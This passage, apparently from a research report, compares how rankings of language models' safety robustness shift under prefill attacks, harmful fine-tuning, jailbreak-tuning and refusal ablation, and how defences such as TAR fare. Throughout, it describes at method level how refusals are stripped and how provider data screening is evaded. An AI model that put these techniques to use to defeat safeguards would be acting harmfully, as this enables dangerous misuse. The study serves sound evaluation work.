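- Qwen3-Next Instruct was 10 points more robust than GLM-4.7 on plain requests and about 13 points less robust with a prefill. Both gaps exceed three standard errors.
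- GPT-OSS was 15 points more robust than GLM-4.7 on plain requests and about 17 points less robust with a prefill. Both gaps exceed four standard errors.

The remaining swap, between GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next Instruct, rests on a gap of three points under prefill and could easily be chance.

The approximation at the start of the section fits the Kimi case well. Dividing each model's plain rate by its prefill rate gives a value for a of about 9% for Kimi and 21% for GLM. Kimi starts to comply less than half as often as GLM, but is more likely to finish once it has started. A buyer who looked only at the chat ranking would have chosen Kimi, whose refusals depend more on the first words of the response.

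These reversals nearly disappear when an attacker tries all 23 strategies. Five of the six models then fail on 96.1% to 100% of requests. Kimi gave a harmful answer to all 179 requests, and GLM-4.7 to all but seven. That difference would be statistically significant under an exact test, but few attackers would care about it.

The order also depends on which prefills the testers try. Some strategies in the study worked well only against particular models, such as one that worked mainly against GPT-OSS and Kimi. Kien Do of the security company Trend Micro cites a paper by Dotsinski and Eustratiadis in which a single kind of prefill reached success rates of up to 95% on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and 77% on Llama 3.1 8B. That would make Llama more robust. Struppek and colleagues tried a larger set of strategies and found no such advantage for Llama. Their best strategy succeeded on 93.3%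 of requests for Llama 3.1 8B and 88.8% for Qwen3 8B. The two papers may not have used the same Qwen version or comparable judges, so this is only a hint of how much the choice of prefill matters.

### How much depends on the judges

The judges were GPT-OSS-Safeguard, from OpenAI, and Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba. OpenAI's judge rates from 0 to 5 how much an answer would help with the harmful request, and the study counted ratings of 4 and 5. Alibaba's judge only labels an answer harmful or not. This table gives the five-try rates again, calculated separately for each judge.

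| Model | OpenAI's judge, plain | OpenAI's judge, prefill | Alibaba's judge, plain | Alibaba's judge, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 1.7% | 87.7% | 6.7% | 97.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.2% | 91.6% | 46.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 7.8% | 88.8% | 69.8% | 99.4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 11.7% | 96.6% | 52.0% | 97.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23.5% | 84.4% | 24.6% | 87.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.4% | 96.6% | 83.8% | 100% |

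Qwen3-Next Thinking loses its large lead under prefill when each judge is counted separately. Its rate in the earlier table was only 32.4% because both judges had to object to the same answer. Each judge alone found harmful answers to most requests, so the two must mostly have objected to different answers. The same happened with the largest Qwen3-2507 Thinking model, which had rates of 92.7% and 97.2% under the separate judges but 43.0% when they had to agree. A plausible explanation is that these models often write harmful text in their reasoning and then refuse, and a judge could reasonably score such an answer either way. This weakens the claim that Alibaba's newer reasoning models resist prefills better than other models.

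GLM-4.7 has the lowest success rate under prefill by either judge alone, although it is only three points below Qwen3-Next Thinking by OpenAI's judge. The chat rankings are the uncertain part of the reversals. By OpenAI's judge, Kimi is still more robust than GLM on plain requests and less robust with a prefill. By Alibaba's judge, Kimi is less robust in both cases, so there is no reversal. Neither judge alone shows a clear reversal between Qwen3-Next Instruct and GLM-4.7. The two models are too close to separate under prefill by OpenAI's judge, and GLM is more robust in both chat and prefill by Alibaba's.

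The order is even less stable on StrongREJECT, the study's second set of requests. By the two-judge rule, tau between plain requests and the best prefill strategy is only 0.20. DeepSeek-R1 is the least robust model on plain requests (17.3%) and the second most robust with a prefill (66.8%). Kimi and GLM do not reverse on this set because their plain rates are nearly the same (13.4% and 12.1%), though Kimi is again clearly worse with a prefill (85.9% against 72.5%). GPT-OSS and GLM, which reversed on the first set, tie under prefill on this one. Only the reversal between Qwen3-Next Instruct and GLM passes the test on both sets.

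Struppek and colleagues checked some of the judges' labels by hand. They found a few errors in each direction and concluded that these did not change the overall trends. That is a fair conclusion about the size of the prefill effect, which is very large under either judge. It is less certain for the order of particular models, where a few points or a different rule can change which model ranks higher.

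### Prefills inside and outside the reasoning

GPT-OSS 120B resists general prefills better than Qwen3-Next Thinking only when the prefill is limited to the reasoning (25% attack success, compared with 75%). In these reasoning-only tests, GPT-OSS usually wrote a short explanation of why the request was not allowed and then refused.

The researchers also tried to skip the reasoning of Qwen3-Next Thinking, but the model largely ignored the end-of-reasoning marker and reasoned anyway, so they reported no separate results for this attack. An attacker with prefill access will use whichever position works, so the relevant comparison for general prefills is 100% for GPT-OSS 120B against 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, by the two-judge rule. The two models were tied in chat, so prefill access separates them without reversing their ranking.

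Skipping the reasoning makes GPT-OSS worse at mathematics, but a prefill written specifically for the model avoided most of that loss. It succeeded on 92.2% of requests and lowered the mathematics score by 4.8 points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the score fell by 4.1 points.

A tailored prefill changed the standing of Qwen3-Next Thinking even more. The best general strategy had a success rate of 32.4% against the model, and the tailored prefill raised this to 54.8%. Ending the reasoning early as well raised it to 83.8%. Qwen3-Next Thinking remains somewhat more robust than GPT-OSS when both face tailored attacks, but its lead shrinks from 58 points to eight. The researchers say they did little tuning, so a determined attacker might do better against either model.

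Its first place among the six is also in doubt. GLM-4.7 scored 73.7% under the best general strategy, lower than 83.8%, but the researchers wrote no tailored prefill for GLM. Since GLM already failed on 96.1% of requests when they combined the general strategies, a tailored prefill would probably raise its five-try score as well. These results don't show which of the two would come first.

### Harmful text in the reasoning

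The scores for four of the six models depend heavily on counting harmful text in the reasoning even when the model refuses in its final answer. When a prefill succeeded against DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking or the Qwen3 reasoning models, nearly all the harmful text was typically in the reasoning. Struppek and colleagues read several of these cases and found well-organised instructions or working code.

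On a service that shows customers only the final answer, these four models would probably look much more robust, while Qwen3-Next Instruct, which has no separate reasoning stage, would score the same.

The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1 with its reasoning skipped. Its five-try rate on plain requests fell from 53.6% to 7.8%, the same as Kimi-K2-Thinking's, which would have moved it from last place to a tie for third or fourth. With the best prefill strategy, the rate fell from 96.1% to 66.5%. Skipping the reasoning made DeepSeek-R1 safer by this measure but GPT-OSS far less safe, so a ranking of models with reasoning on is a poor guide to their order with it off.

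Compression is unlikely to explain the reversals, because the researchers used the same copy of each model with and without a prefill.

### Two stress tests of newer models

Later tests by FAR.AI suggest that developers have not solved the problem in newer open-weight models. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* reports that the same short prefill raised the model's compliance from 0.3% to as much as 99.4% and worked in every threat domain tested, so an attacker does not need to adapt it to each question.

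This model is also more capable than the ones in the February study. Moonshot AI reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. High compliance is more worrying in a more capable model, although a coding score does not measure how much the model could help with a weapon.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which FAR.AI tested in May 2026, looks almost identical on these two measures, at 0% and 99.6%. The two models are therefore tied with direct requests and tied again with a prefill. (The tests were six months apart and may have used different requests, but no plausible difference between them would create a clear order from gaps this small.)

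However, the public jailbreak that needed only chat access worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro as well as the prefill did, so there is no reversal in the ranking to explain. Chat access alone was enough to raise the attack success rate from 0% to 100%. Across the three attacks that Struppek and colleagues tried, the success rate was at least 98% in every threat domain, and the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

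That result makes any chat score based on direct requests weaker evidence of robustness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would rank first on direct requests and last on the jailbreak. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 0.3% likewise measures only how the model handles direct requests, not how it would handle a good jailbreak.

The same limitation applies to the six-model table. Its plain columns come from repeated requests with no jailbreak, which is a weak chat attack even with 115 tries. GLM-4.7 changed places with three other models between plain requests and prefills. To show that prefill access caused this, testers would also have to attack all four models with good jailbreaks in chat and find the same order as with plain requests. If a chat jailbreak also put GLM-4.7 ahead of the other three, the reversals would reflect the strength of the attack more than the level of access.

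### Which customers can still prefill

Anthropic is the clearest example of a provider withdrawing prefill from its customers. The list of affected models, Claude 4.6 and later, comes from Agno's changelog rather than Anthropic.

If that list is right, almost none of Anthropic's current models accept prefilling. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* names 16 current models, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 is older than version 4.6. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to retired models fail, so prefill access to older models will end when Anthropic retires them. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they manage, so an older model could remain available there for longer.

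OpenAI appears to have declined to offer prefilling rather than withdrawn it. An OpenAI engineer quoted by Do told a developer on the company's forum that it had "no plans to allow pre-fill", but added that the feature would be useful. This is a second-hand report of an informal reply, not a published policy. DeepSeek's API still accepted prefills in FAR.AI's test, so an attacker could use them without downloading the weights.

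Withdrawing prefill protects a closed model but does not make the model itself more robust. The model is just as likely to continue after an opening that agrees to the request (c in the approximation), and this would matter again if someone stole the weights. The chat ranking applies to ordinary customers of a model without prefill support. But outside testers also lose access to prefill, so they cannot check how such a model would respond to it or place the model in the prefill ranking with Kimi and DeepSeek.

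## Rankings after fine-tuning

A prefill changes the start of a model's answer but not the model itself, so models can still differ in *c*, the chance that they continue with harmful help after an agreeable opening. Fine-tuning can also raise *c*. With enough training, an attacker can usually get a model to neither refuse at the start nor stop halfway, so fine-tuning more often makes models tie at the maximum attack success rate than reverses their ranking.

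### Why refusals disappear and abilities remain

A model learns most of what it knows from a very large body of text. Refusal training comes later, uses far less data, and mostly changes how often the model refuses to provide that knowledge. A little training to comply can reverse this change because the model still has the knowledge.

*Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026) tracked this process in Llama 3.1 8B, using training data that contained nothing harmful. The model was already very likely to give the helpful answers in the data, so training hardly changed that probability. Instead, training lowered its probability of refusing, and did so just as steadily for harmful requests that were not in the data. A customer could cause this by accident. Training the model to stop refusing harmless questions cut its wrongful refusals from 8.8%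 to 0.4%, but raised its rate of harmful answers to harmful requests from 11.3% to 87.3%.

An example with invented numbers shows why this leads to ties. Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and model B 70%, and each round of hostile training halves the refusals of both. After six rounds, A refuses about 1.5% and B about 1.1%, so the gap has shrunk from 29 points to less than half a point. If B instead loses only a third of its refusals per round, the order reverses after two rounds, when B refuses 31% and A 25%. After ten rounds, both refuse less than 2% and are tied. The order can therefore reverse before the models tie, and testers will see the reversal only if they stop training at the right moment.

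### Closed models that customers could fine-tune

In February 2025, FAR.AI tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also tested a distilled DeepSeek R1, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. *Illusory Safety* reports that before fine-tuning, all four models refused almost every request, and the highest harmfulness score on StrongREJECT was Gemini's 6%. After fine-tuning, they rarely refused, and every score was above 80%.

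Before fine-tuning, the models scored within six points of one another, so there was little difference in ranking to begin with. Chat jailbreaks separated them slightly more. FAR.AI tried about a dozen and found R1 somewhat less robust than the others, though the differences depended heavily on the jailbreak. Fine-tuning made both differences irrelevant. Even the request that the fine-tuned models refused most often was answered seven times across more than 30 versions of the attack.

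Small differences above 80% don't show which model is more robust, because the models were fine-tuned on different data. The data for GPT-4o and Claude contained a much smaller share of harmful examples than the data for Gemini and R1, because the providers of GPT-4o and Claude screened it.

FAR.AI's larger study, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, July 2025), removed this problem by using the same share of harmful data for seven closed models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. It compared plain training on harmful data with jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to obey a particular jailbreak and then uses that jailbreak on it.

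After plain harmful training, scores varied widely, with GPT-4o at about 0.35 out of 1. After the strongest kind of jailbreak-tuning, every model scored close to the maximum. For comparison, the researchers tried several more chat jailbreaks once each, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored below 0.6 and the other models below 0.5. Most of the OpenAI models kept their general knowledge after jailbreak-tuning, but GPT-4.1 mini lost some after every kind of fine-tuning.

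Murphy and colleagues say they do not know why jailbreak-tuning brings the models' scores so close together. Part of the reason must be that no score can exceed 1, so a strong enough attack pushes all the scores close to that limit. The test also used only 60 requests, too few to reliably detect gaps of less than about ten points near the top of the scale.

The robustness gap between Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash narrowed under a stronger attack. Google's service did not screen training data, so the researchers could also train both models on harmful examples alone. Compared with the diluted data, this raised the harmfulness score of Gemini 1.5 Flash by around 50 percentage points, but that of Gemini 2.0 Flash by only 10 to 20, probably because its score was already near the maximum. Some 30 to 40 points of Gemini 1.5 Flash's apparent lead in robustness therefore came from the weakness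 of the attack with diluted data.

### What data moderation does to a ranking

OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock, the cloud service that offered Claude 3 Haiku for fine-tuning, both screened the training data that customers uploaded. The screening didn't stop the attacks, but it limited how much harmful data they could contain. It did block plain harmful training on Claude, so Claude has no score for that attack.

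A ranking measured through fine-tuning services reflects the providers' screening as well as the models. If one provider tightened its screening, its model could rank higher against attackers who use the service, but not against attackers who have the weights.

Providers can add further defenses. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists data screening, interventions during training and evaluations of the finished model. It also describes experiments on GPT-4 in which an attack got past data screening, safety data added to the training set, a post-training evaluation and an output filter. These defenses would give less careful attackers more trouble. According to *Illusory Safety*, a simple output filter would have protected the closed models against the attack used in February 2025.

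### A reversal among OpenAI's models

Newer models have since replaced all of those in the two FAR.AI studies. Yoon and colleagues ran a more recent test of a fine-tuning service in April 2026. They covered every OpenAI model then documented as supporting preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another. The newest were the three GPT-4.1 models, which were already much older than the test.

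The researchers sampled five answers to each of 300 harmful requests and reported the average success rate. The table's rates before fine-tuning are calculated from the multiples they reported. The mathematics scores come from GSM8k, a set of school-level word problems.

| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 5.9% | 81.7% | 82.5% | 76.7% |
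| GPT-4.1 | 6.6% | 70.2% | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 9.8% | 54.8% | 85.3% | 86.4% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9% | 59.1% | 86.3% | 92.2% |

Five of the six pairs changed order, which gives a tau of −0.67. With only four models, random orders would produce a value at least that far from zero a third of the time, and some of the starting gaps are within measurement error. But two of the swaps pass the test for a real reversal even if each request counts only once. GPT-4o was less robust than both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano before fine-tuning and more robust than both afterwards. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in the same way, so different training settings cannot explain the reversal between them.

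This looks like the middle stage in the invented example. GPT-4.1 started with more refusals than GPT-4o and lost them faster, but neither model had reached the ceiling. Both came close to the ceiling under the stronger attack in the July 2025 study. A reversal in the ranking at the middle stage still matters if a provider's screening blocks the stronger attacks.

Screening would probably not have stopped this attack. OpenAI's service rejected an older, similar attack on the GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of the training data that Yoon and colleagues used. They also asked five recent language models to look for signs of bad intent in the data. Four found none, and the fifth, Claude Opus 4.7, flagged only 8% of the examples.

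Developers can run fine-tuning tests before a release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss to find its worst-case behaviour. Outsiders cannot run them on closed models that do not offer fine-tuning access, and prefill tests have the same limit.

### Twenty-one open-weight models

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, which makes much larger comparisons possible. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Some are base models, while others have had post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant and usually teaches it to refuse. The five models with added defences are all versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

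Six of the nine attacks train the model on harmful data, and three of those six are forms of jailbreak-tuning. Two train it on harmless data to imitate ordinary customisation. The ninth changes the model's internal representation of the request without changing its weights.

For each combination of a model and a training attack, the researchers ran 40 trials with different training settings and kept the most harmful result within their 10% limit on lost MMLU-Pro score. The ninth attack ran with fixed settings because a search would have taken too much compute. Searching makes a ranking fairer, because a single setting may suit one model better than another, and the difference would look like robustness. The 10% limit is somewhat rough, since it allows a model that scores 45% to lose 4.5 points, which is only about 1.5 standard errors on the 560 questions used.

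Worst-case scores were above 0.74 for every model and between 0.86 and 0.90 for the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These undefended models' average scores over the malicious attacks were between 0.82 and 0.85. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models.

Tampering can nearly eliminate a large difference between models' scores. Before tampering, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter assistant scored 0.64 and its base model 0.31, a gap of 33 points. Afterwards, their averages were at most three points apart. The untampered base model often gave incoherent answers or failed to follow the instructions, so its lower score was not a sign of better safeguards.

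Post-training had opposite effects in the other two families. The researchers scored the answers with two automated judges, and the table gives the second judge's average score across the malicious attacks. Higher scores mean more harmful answers.

| Model | Base | With post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
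| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Post-training helped Qwen3 and hurt Llama 3 at every size, but the differences at 8 billion parameters are only 0.03. Scores from the first judge, which produced the main results, changed in the same directions. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, that judge's average scores were 0.84 without post-training and 0.76 with it, and the worst-case scores were closer, at 0.89 and 0.85.

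The reasons differ between the Qwen and Llama families. After tampering, the post-trained Qwen3 4B refused 15% of requests, compared with 9% for its base model, and its harmful answers were slightly less specific and convincing. The two Llama 8B models both refused 10% of requests, but the post-trained one wrote slightly better answers, so its higher score reflects greater ability rather than weaker safeguards. The 1B Llama was the only one whose post-trained version also refused less often than its base model (12% against 20%).

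In a smaller set of tests, the larger models were no more robust to harmful training than the 8-billion-parameter versions. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3 32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3 8B.

### Defences that change places

Reversals are most pronounced among models that researchers have hardened against one kind of attack. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR, a defence that simulates hostile fine-tuning during safety training. They compared it with ordinary refusal training and three other defences:

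- Representation rerouting changes a model's internal representations of harmful inputs so that they no longer resemble the originals.
- R2D2 trains a model against automatically generated jailbreaks.
- RepNoise pushes the internal representations of harmful content towards random noise.

The table gives the success rate of chat jailbreaks before and after fine-tuning, averaged over five fine-tuning attacks. The MT-Bench score, out of 10, measures the quality of the model's conversation before the attacks.

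| Defence | Base model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 84.8% | 8.0 |
| Refusal training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 14.7% | 72.5% | 8.1 |
| RepNoise | Llama-2-7B | 18.8% | 74.5% | 6.2 |
| R2D2 | Zephyr-7B | 25.0% | 78.3% | 6.0 |
| TAR | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 31.4% | 63.9% | 6.3 |

Representation rerouting fell from first place to last, and TAR rose from last to first. Seven of the ten pairs changed order, giving a Kendall's tau of −0.40. The paper's text gives 61.7% for TAR after fine-tuning, but its tables give 63.9%.

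R2D2 and RepNoise started from different base models, so their results depend partly on the base model as well as the defence. The other three models, which used refusal training, representation rerouting and TAR, share a base, and their order reversed completely after fine-tuning. The reversal between representation rerouting and TAR would be clear with only 100 test requests, while the one between refusal training and TAR would need about 230.

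These defences had different aims. Tamirisa and colleagues did not try to make TAR resist chat jailbreaks, which worked on it about twice as often as on the model with ordinary refusal training. The model with the best score after fine-tuning would therefore have been a bad choice for a company that offered only chat access.

The five fine-tuning attacks all used the same harmful dataset, and the researchers did not search for the best settings against each model. Hossain and colleagues later ran their search on the TAR model released by the original team. Its worst-case harmfulness was only 0.12 lower than the undefended model's score of 0.88.

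TAR offered some resistance to the average attack. After malicious tampering, the model defended with TAR refused 38% of requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model, and the second judge gave it an average score of 0.41, compared with 0.76. But TAR's worst-case advantage was smaller, and the worst case is more relevant when an attacker can try several methods. When the researchers applied TAR to three models themselves, it lowered the average score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two.

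After tampering, the model with representation rerouting refused about as often as the undefended model. In the 2024 comparison, it had done clearly worse than a model with ordinary refusal training, so this reversal in the ranking looks more like a tie under stronger attacks.

Another defence, Booster, tries to limit how much a model can learn from harmful fine-tuning, but its effect depends heavily on the strength of the attack. A tuned version of Booster lowered the harmfulness score of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened attack, but harmfulness scores were at least 0.82 for every version of Booster and TAR in the same experiment when the attack was at full strength. A defence that withstands fine-tuning may still fail against a simpler attack.

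### Robustness bought with lost ability

TAR's resistance came with a large drop in general capability. The released model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 45%. Part of the drop was due to formatting, because TAR did not give the letter of its chosen answer in 22% of responses. A more lenient grader raised its score to 24%, still far below the undefended model's.

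A model's harmfulness score can fall because the model has become worse at everything. After tampering, the smallest Qwen3 base model had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The two refused about equally often (12% and 10%), and the smaller model scored lower because it wrote poorer answers. It would rank as more robust without having better safeguards.

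Some defences make a model much less capable without making it much safer. Hossain and colleagues applied two of these, CTRL and T-Vaccine, to Llama models. MMLU-Pro scores fell from 38–46% to 7–9%, slightly below the roughly 10% expected from guessing, yet the models' harmfulness after malicious attacks still averaged at least 0.70. The researchers suspect that their training settings or data caused some of CTRL's damage, since ordinary training on the same data had the same effect.

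An attack can also make a model less capable. Without the 10% limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3 8B produced by one attack scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59% before the attack. FAR.AI had the same problem in February 2025. One version of the distilled R1 scored over 93% for harmfulness and refused only 1.7% of requests, but it had stopped reasoning and its answers were much worse, so FAR.AI instead reported a version that scored lower for harmfulness but still gave detailed answers.

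One way to account for ability is to include it in the score. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, test a model repeatedly during hostile training and multiply two numbers each time:

score(t) = safety(t) × ability(t)

Here, t is the point reached in training, safety is the error rate on questions about hazardous biology, and ability is the average accuracy on three general tests. The final result summarises this score over the whole attack, so a model that resists the attack for longer does better than one that fails immediately, even if both end up in the same state.

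TAR scored 0.917 for safety but 0.144 for ability, and its overall score of 0.145 was the lowest of the 11 models. Ordinary Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316 overall. Even random guessing on four-option questions would score higher than TAR, with 0.75 for safety, 0.25 for ability and about 0.19 overall. TAR's below-chance accuracy suggests that it often gave no valid answer, as it did on MMLU-Pro, so its score may understate its knowledge.

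A combined score can also hide why a model did badly. Dahlgren and Muhamed report separate safety and ability scores too, and these show that TAR's problem was ability. The differences between the other models are often too small to interpret. The models in second to fifth place scored between 0.316 and 0.334, with only 100 questions per test.

A limit on ability loss, such as the 10% limit used by Hossain and colleagues, accounts for damage done by the attack but not by the defence, because they measured the loss from the model just before the attack. The TAR model started at 18%, so an attack could stay within the limit and leave it scoring about 16%, while the undefended model had to stay above 40%. A fair comparison of the two therefore also needs the model's ability before the defence was added.

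## Rankings after direct edits to weights and activations

Refusal ablation removes a model's refusals without training it. A chat model's activations differ in a consistent way between harmful and harmless requests, and part of that difference leads the model to refuse. In many models, this part is close to a single direction in the space of activations. The attacker removes it, either from the weights or from the activations while the model runs, and the model then tends to treat a harmful request like any other.

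An attacker needs example requests to find the refusal signal, but not harmful answers, because the edit doesn't teach the model anything new, whereas fine-tuning on harmful data requires someone to write or collect those answers.

### Cost and damage to ability

Ablation takes little time or compute for anyone who has the hardware to run the model. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) edited models of 22 to 32 billion parameters on a single data-centre processor. An automated search for a good edit took a median of 18 minutes with the methods that remove one or a few directions, and 81 minutes with a more elaborate method.

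Ablation can also do less damage than fine-tuning. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) applied both attacks to the same Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models and had another model grade their answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 93% before tampering, 92% after ablation and 70% after fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples. Larger models lost less from fine-tuning, and Llama 3.1 405B dropped five points. Multiple-choice scores in hazardous biology hardly changed after either attack, so a knowledge test would have missed the damage.

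Some edits fail or harm the model. Dombrowski and colleagues could not produce a usable ablated copy of the smallest Qwen2.5 model or of Llama 3.1 405B. Young's main edits changed average scores on five tests by −4.2 to +0.9 points. But one variant, adapted to the architecture of Google's Gemma 4, lowered that model's average score by 21.4 points and its score on a coding test by 53 points.

### Size and the order of models

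Dombrowski and colleagues measured how often each model complied with 283 requests about biological weapons. They also measured its accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge that are harmless in themselves. They multiplied the two to estimate how much dangerous help the model would actually give:

effective dangerous capability = compliance × accuracy

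| Model | Complied, unedited | Complied, ablated | Complied, fine-tuned | Accuracy, ablated | Capability, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 75% | 92% | 79% | 65% | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43% | 99% | 98% | 74% | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 20% | 100% | 95% | 81% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21% | 98% | 92% | 84% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2% | 67% | 58% | 56% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3% | 85% | 70% | 66% | 0.56 |
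| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 98% | 73% | 74% | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 99% | 78% | 82% | 0.81 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was far less robust than the 32-billion one before ablation and more robust after it. The gap after ablation is eight points, or about five standard errors, so the reversal is unlikely to be noise. It also appears after harmful fine-tuning, and on the separate requests about chemical weapons and cyber attacks. Llama 3.1 8B was the most robust Llama model when unedited, but after ablation it complied more often than the two smaller ones.

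Larger Qwen models refused more harmful requests and also knew more. Ablation removed the refusals but left the knowledge, so the larger models were generally more dangerous afterwards. On the combined measure, where higher scores mean more danger, the 1.5B model rose from 0.50 to 0.60 after ablation, while the 32B model rose from 0.16 to 0.81. A developer who compared the two models only with their safeguards intact would therefore have chosen to release the 32B model, even though it was the more dangerous one after ablation.

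The combined measure is only a rough guide. It assumes that a model answers open-ended dangerous questions about as accurately as harmless multiple-choice ones, and a model that always complied but guessed every answer would still score 0.25.

### Ablated copies of three recent models

In the prefill study by Struppek and colleagues, the attack success rates for the refusal-ablated copies were 78.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, 91.6% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 98.3% for GPT-OSS 120B.

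GPT-OSS was more robust than Qwen3-Next Instruct on plain requests, at 0.6% against 5.6%, but less robust after ablation. Both gaps are a little under three standard errors, so this narrowly passes the test for a real reversal. However, the plain figures are each model's best of 23 groups of five tries, while the ablation figures come from a single group. Qwen3-Next Thinking and GPT-OSS were tied on plain requests but 20 points apart after ablation. The order after ablation is the same as under the best general prefill strategies, but two orderings of three models would match by chance one time in six.

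Each rate describes one edited copy, so a better edit of Qwen3-Next Thinking might close the gap. The success rates also don't measure the quality of the answers. Struppek and colleagues had GPT-5.2 compare the best answer from each ablated copy with the best answer from a successful prefill. GPT-5.2 preferred the prefill answer in 86.9% of cases for GPT-OSS, but the ablated copy's answer in 85.8% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. A prefill tailored to Qwen3-Next Thinking narrowed the difference, with GPT-5.2 preferring its answer in 28.5% of comparisons. The most useful attack therefore varies by model, even when several attacks succeed on nearly every request.

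### Newer models against their predecessors

The developer of a popular ablation tool reports that the standard method works easily on older models but is often inadequate on the latest ones. If that were generally true, model developers would be making progress against attackers with access to the weights. Young tested the claim on four pairs of similar-sized models from the same families, and on a fifth pair of smaller models.

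Young edited each model with three methods that remove one or more directions and with ARA, a more elaborate method. ARA adjusts the weights, without looking for a direction, until the model processes harmful requests much like harmless ones. The search was limited to edits that kept the start of the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original. He then sent each edited model 972 harmful requests, once each and with reasoning switched off, and an automated judge labelled the refusals.

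The table gives the share of requests refused, so a higher figure means a more robust model. The averages are calculated from his results for the separate methods.

| Model | Unedited | Direction-based edits, average | ARA | Lowest of all four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8% | 31.3% | 6.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 42.1% | 40.4% | 14.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3% | 61.4% | 26.6% | 26.6% |
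| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3% | 66.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 83.2% | 21.5% | 13.3% | 3.6% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1% | 58.3% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 2409 | 55.7% | 14.5% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.6% | 13.2% | 4.2% | 4.0% |

Newer models were not consistently harder to strip of their refusals. The new Olmo model kept 37 points more of its refusals than its predecessor after the direction-based edits, but slightly fewer after ARA. The new Qwen model resisted ARA much better than the old one, while the new Gemma model resisted it much worse.

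A higher refusal rate before editing did not guarantee a higher one afterward either. Mistral Small 3.2 initially refused 18 points more than its predecessor, but the edits eliminated this lead. The two Olmo models refused about equally often before editing but differed greatly after the direction-based edits. When each of the eight models is scored by its most effective edit, Kendall's tau between the rankings before and after editing is 0.21. Random orders would produce a value at least that far from zero more than half the time.

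Many of these differences could be noise. The search for an edit is partly random, and Young ran it only once for each of the eight models. He repeated it for the small pair, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B, and an edited model's refusal rate changed between runs by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. After ARA, the newer small model refused 14 points more than the older one in the first run but no more than it in the second. If the larger models vary as much, a gap between two of them under the same method must be about 26 points to stand out from the noise. Five of the 16 comparisons between an old and a new model show a gap that large. The newer model refused more in four of these, and the older model refused more in one, Gemma under ARA. Under a different assumption about the noise, only one comparison, for Olmo, shows a large enough gap.

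The ranking also depends on which requests are used. The newer Gemma model's small advantage under direction-based edits came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled himself. On the 772 requests from public sets, the newer model did slightly worse than the older one.

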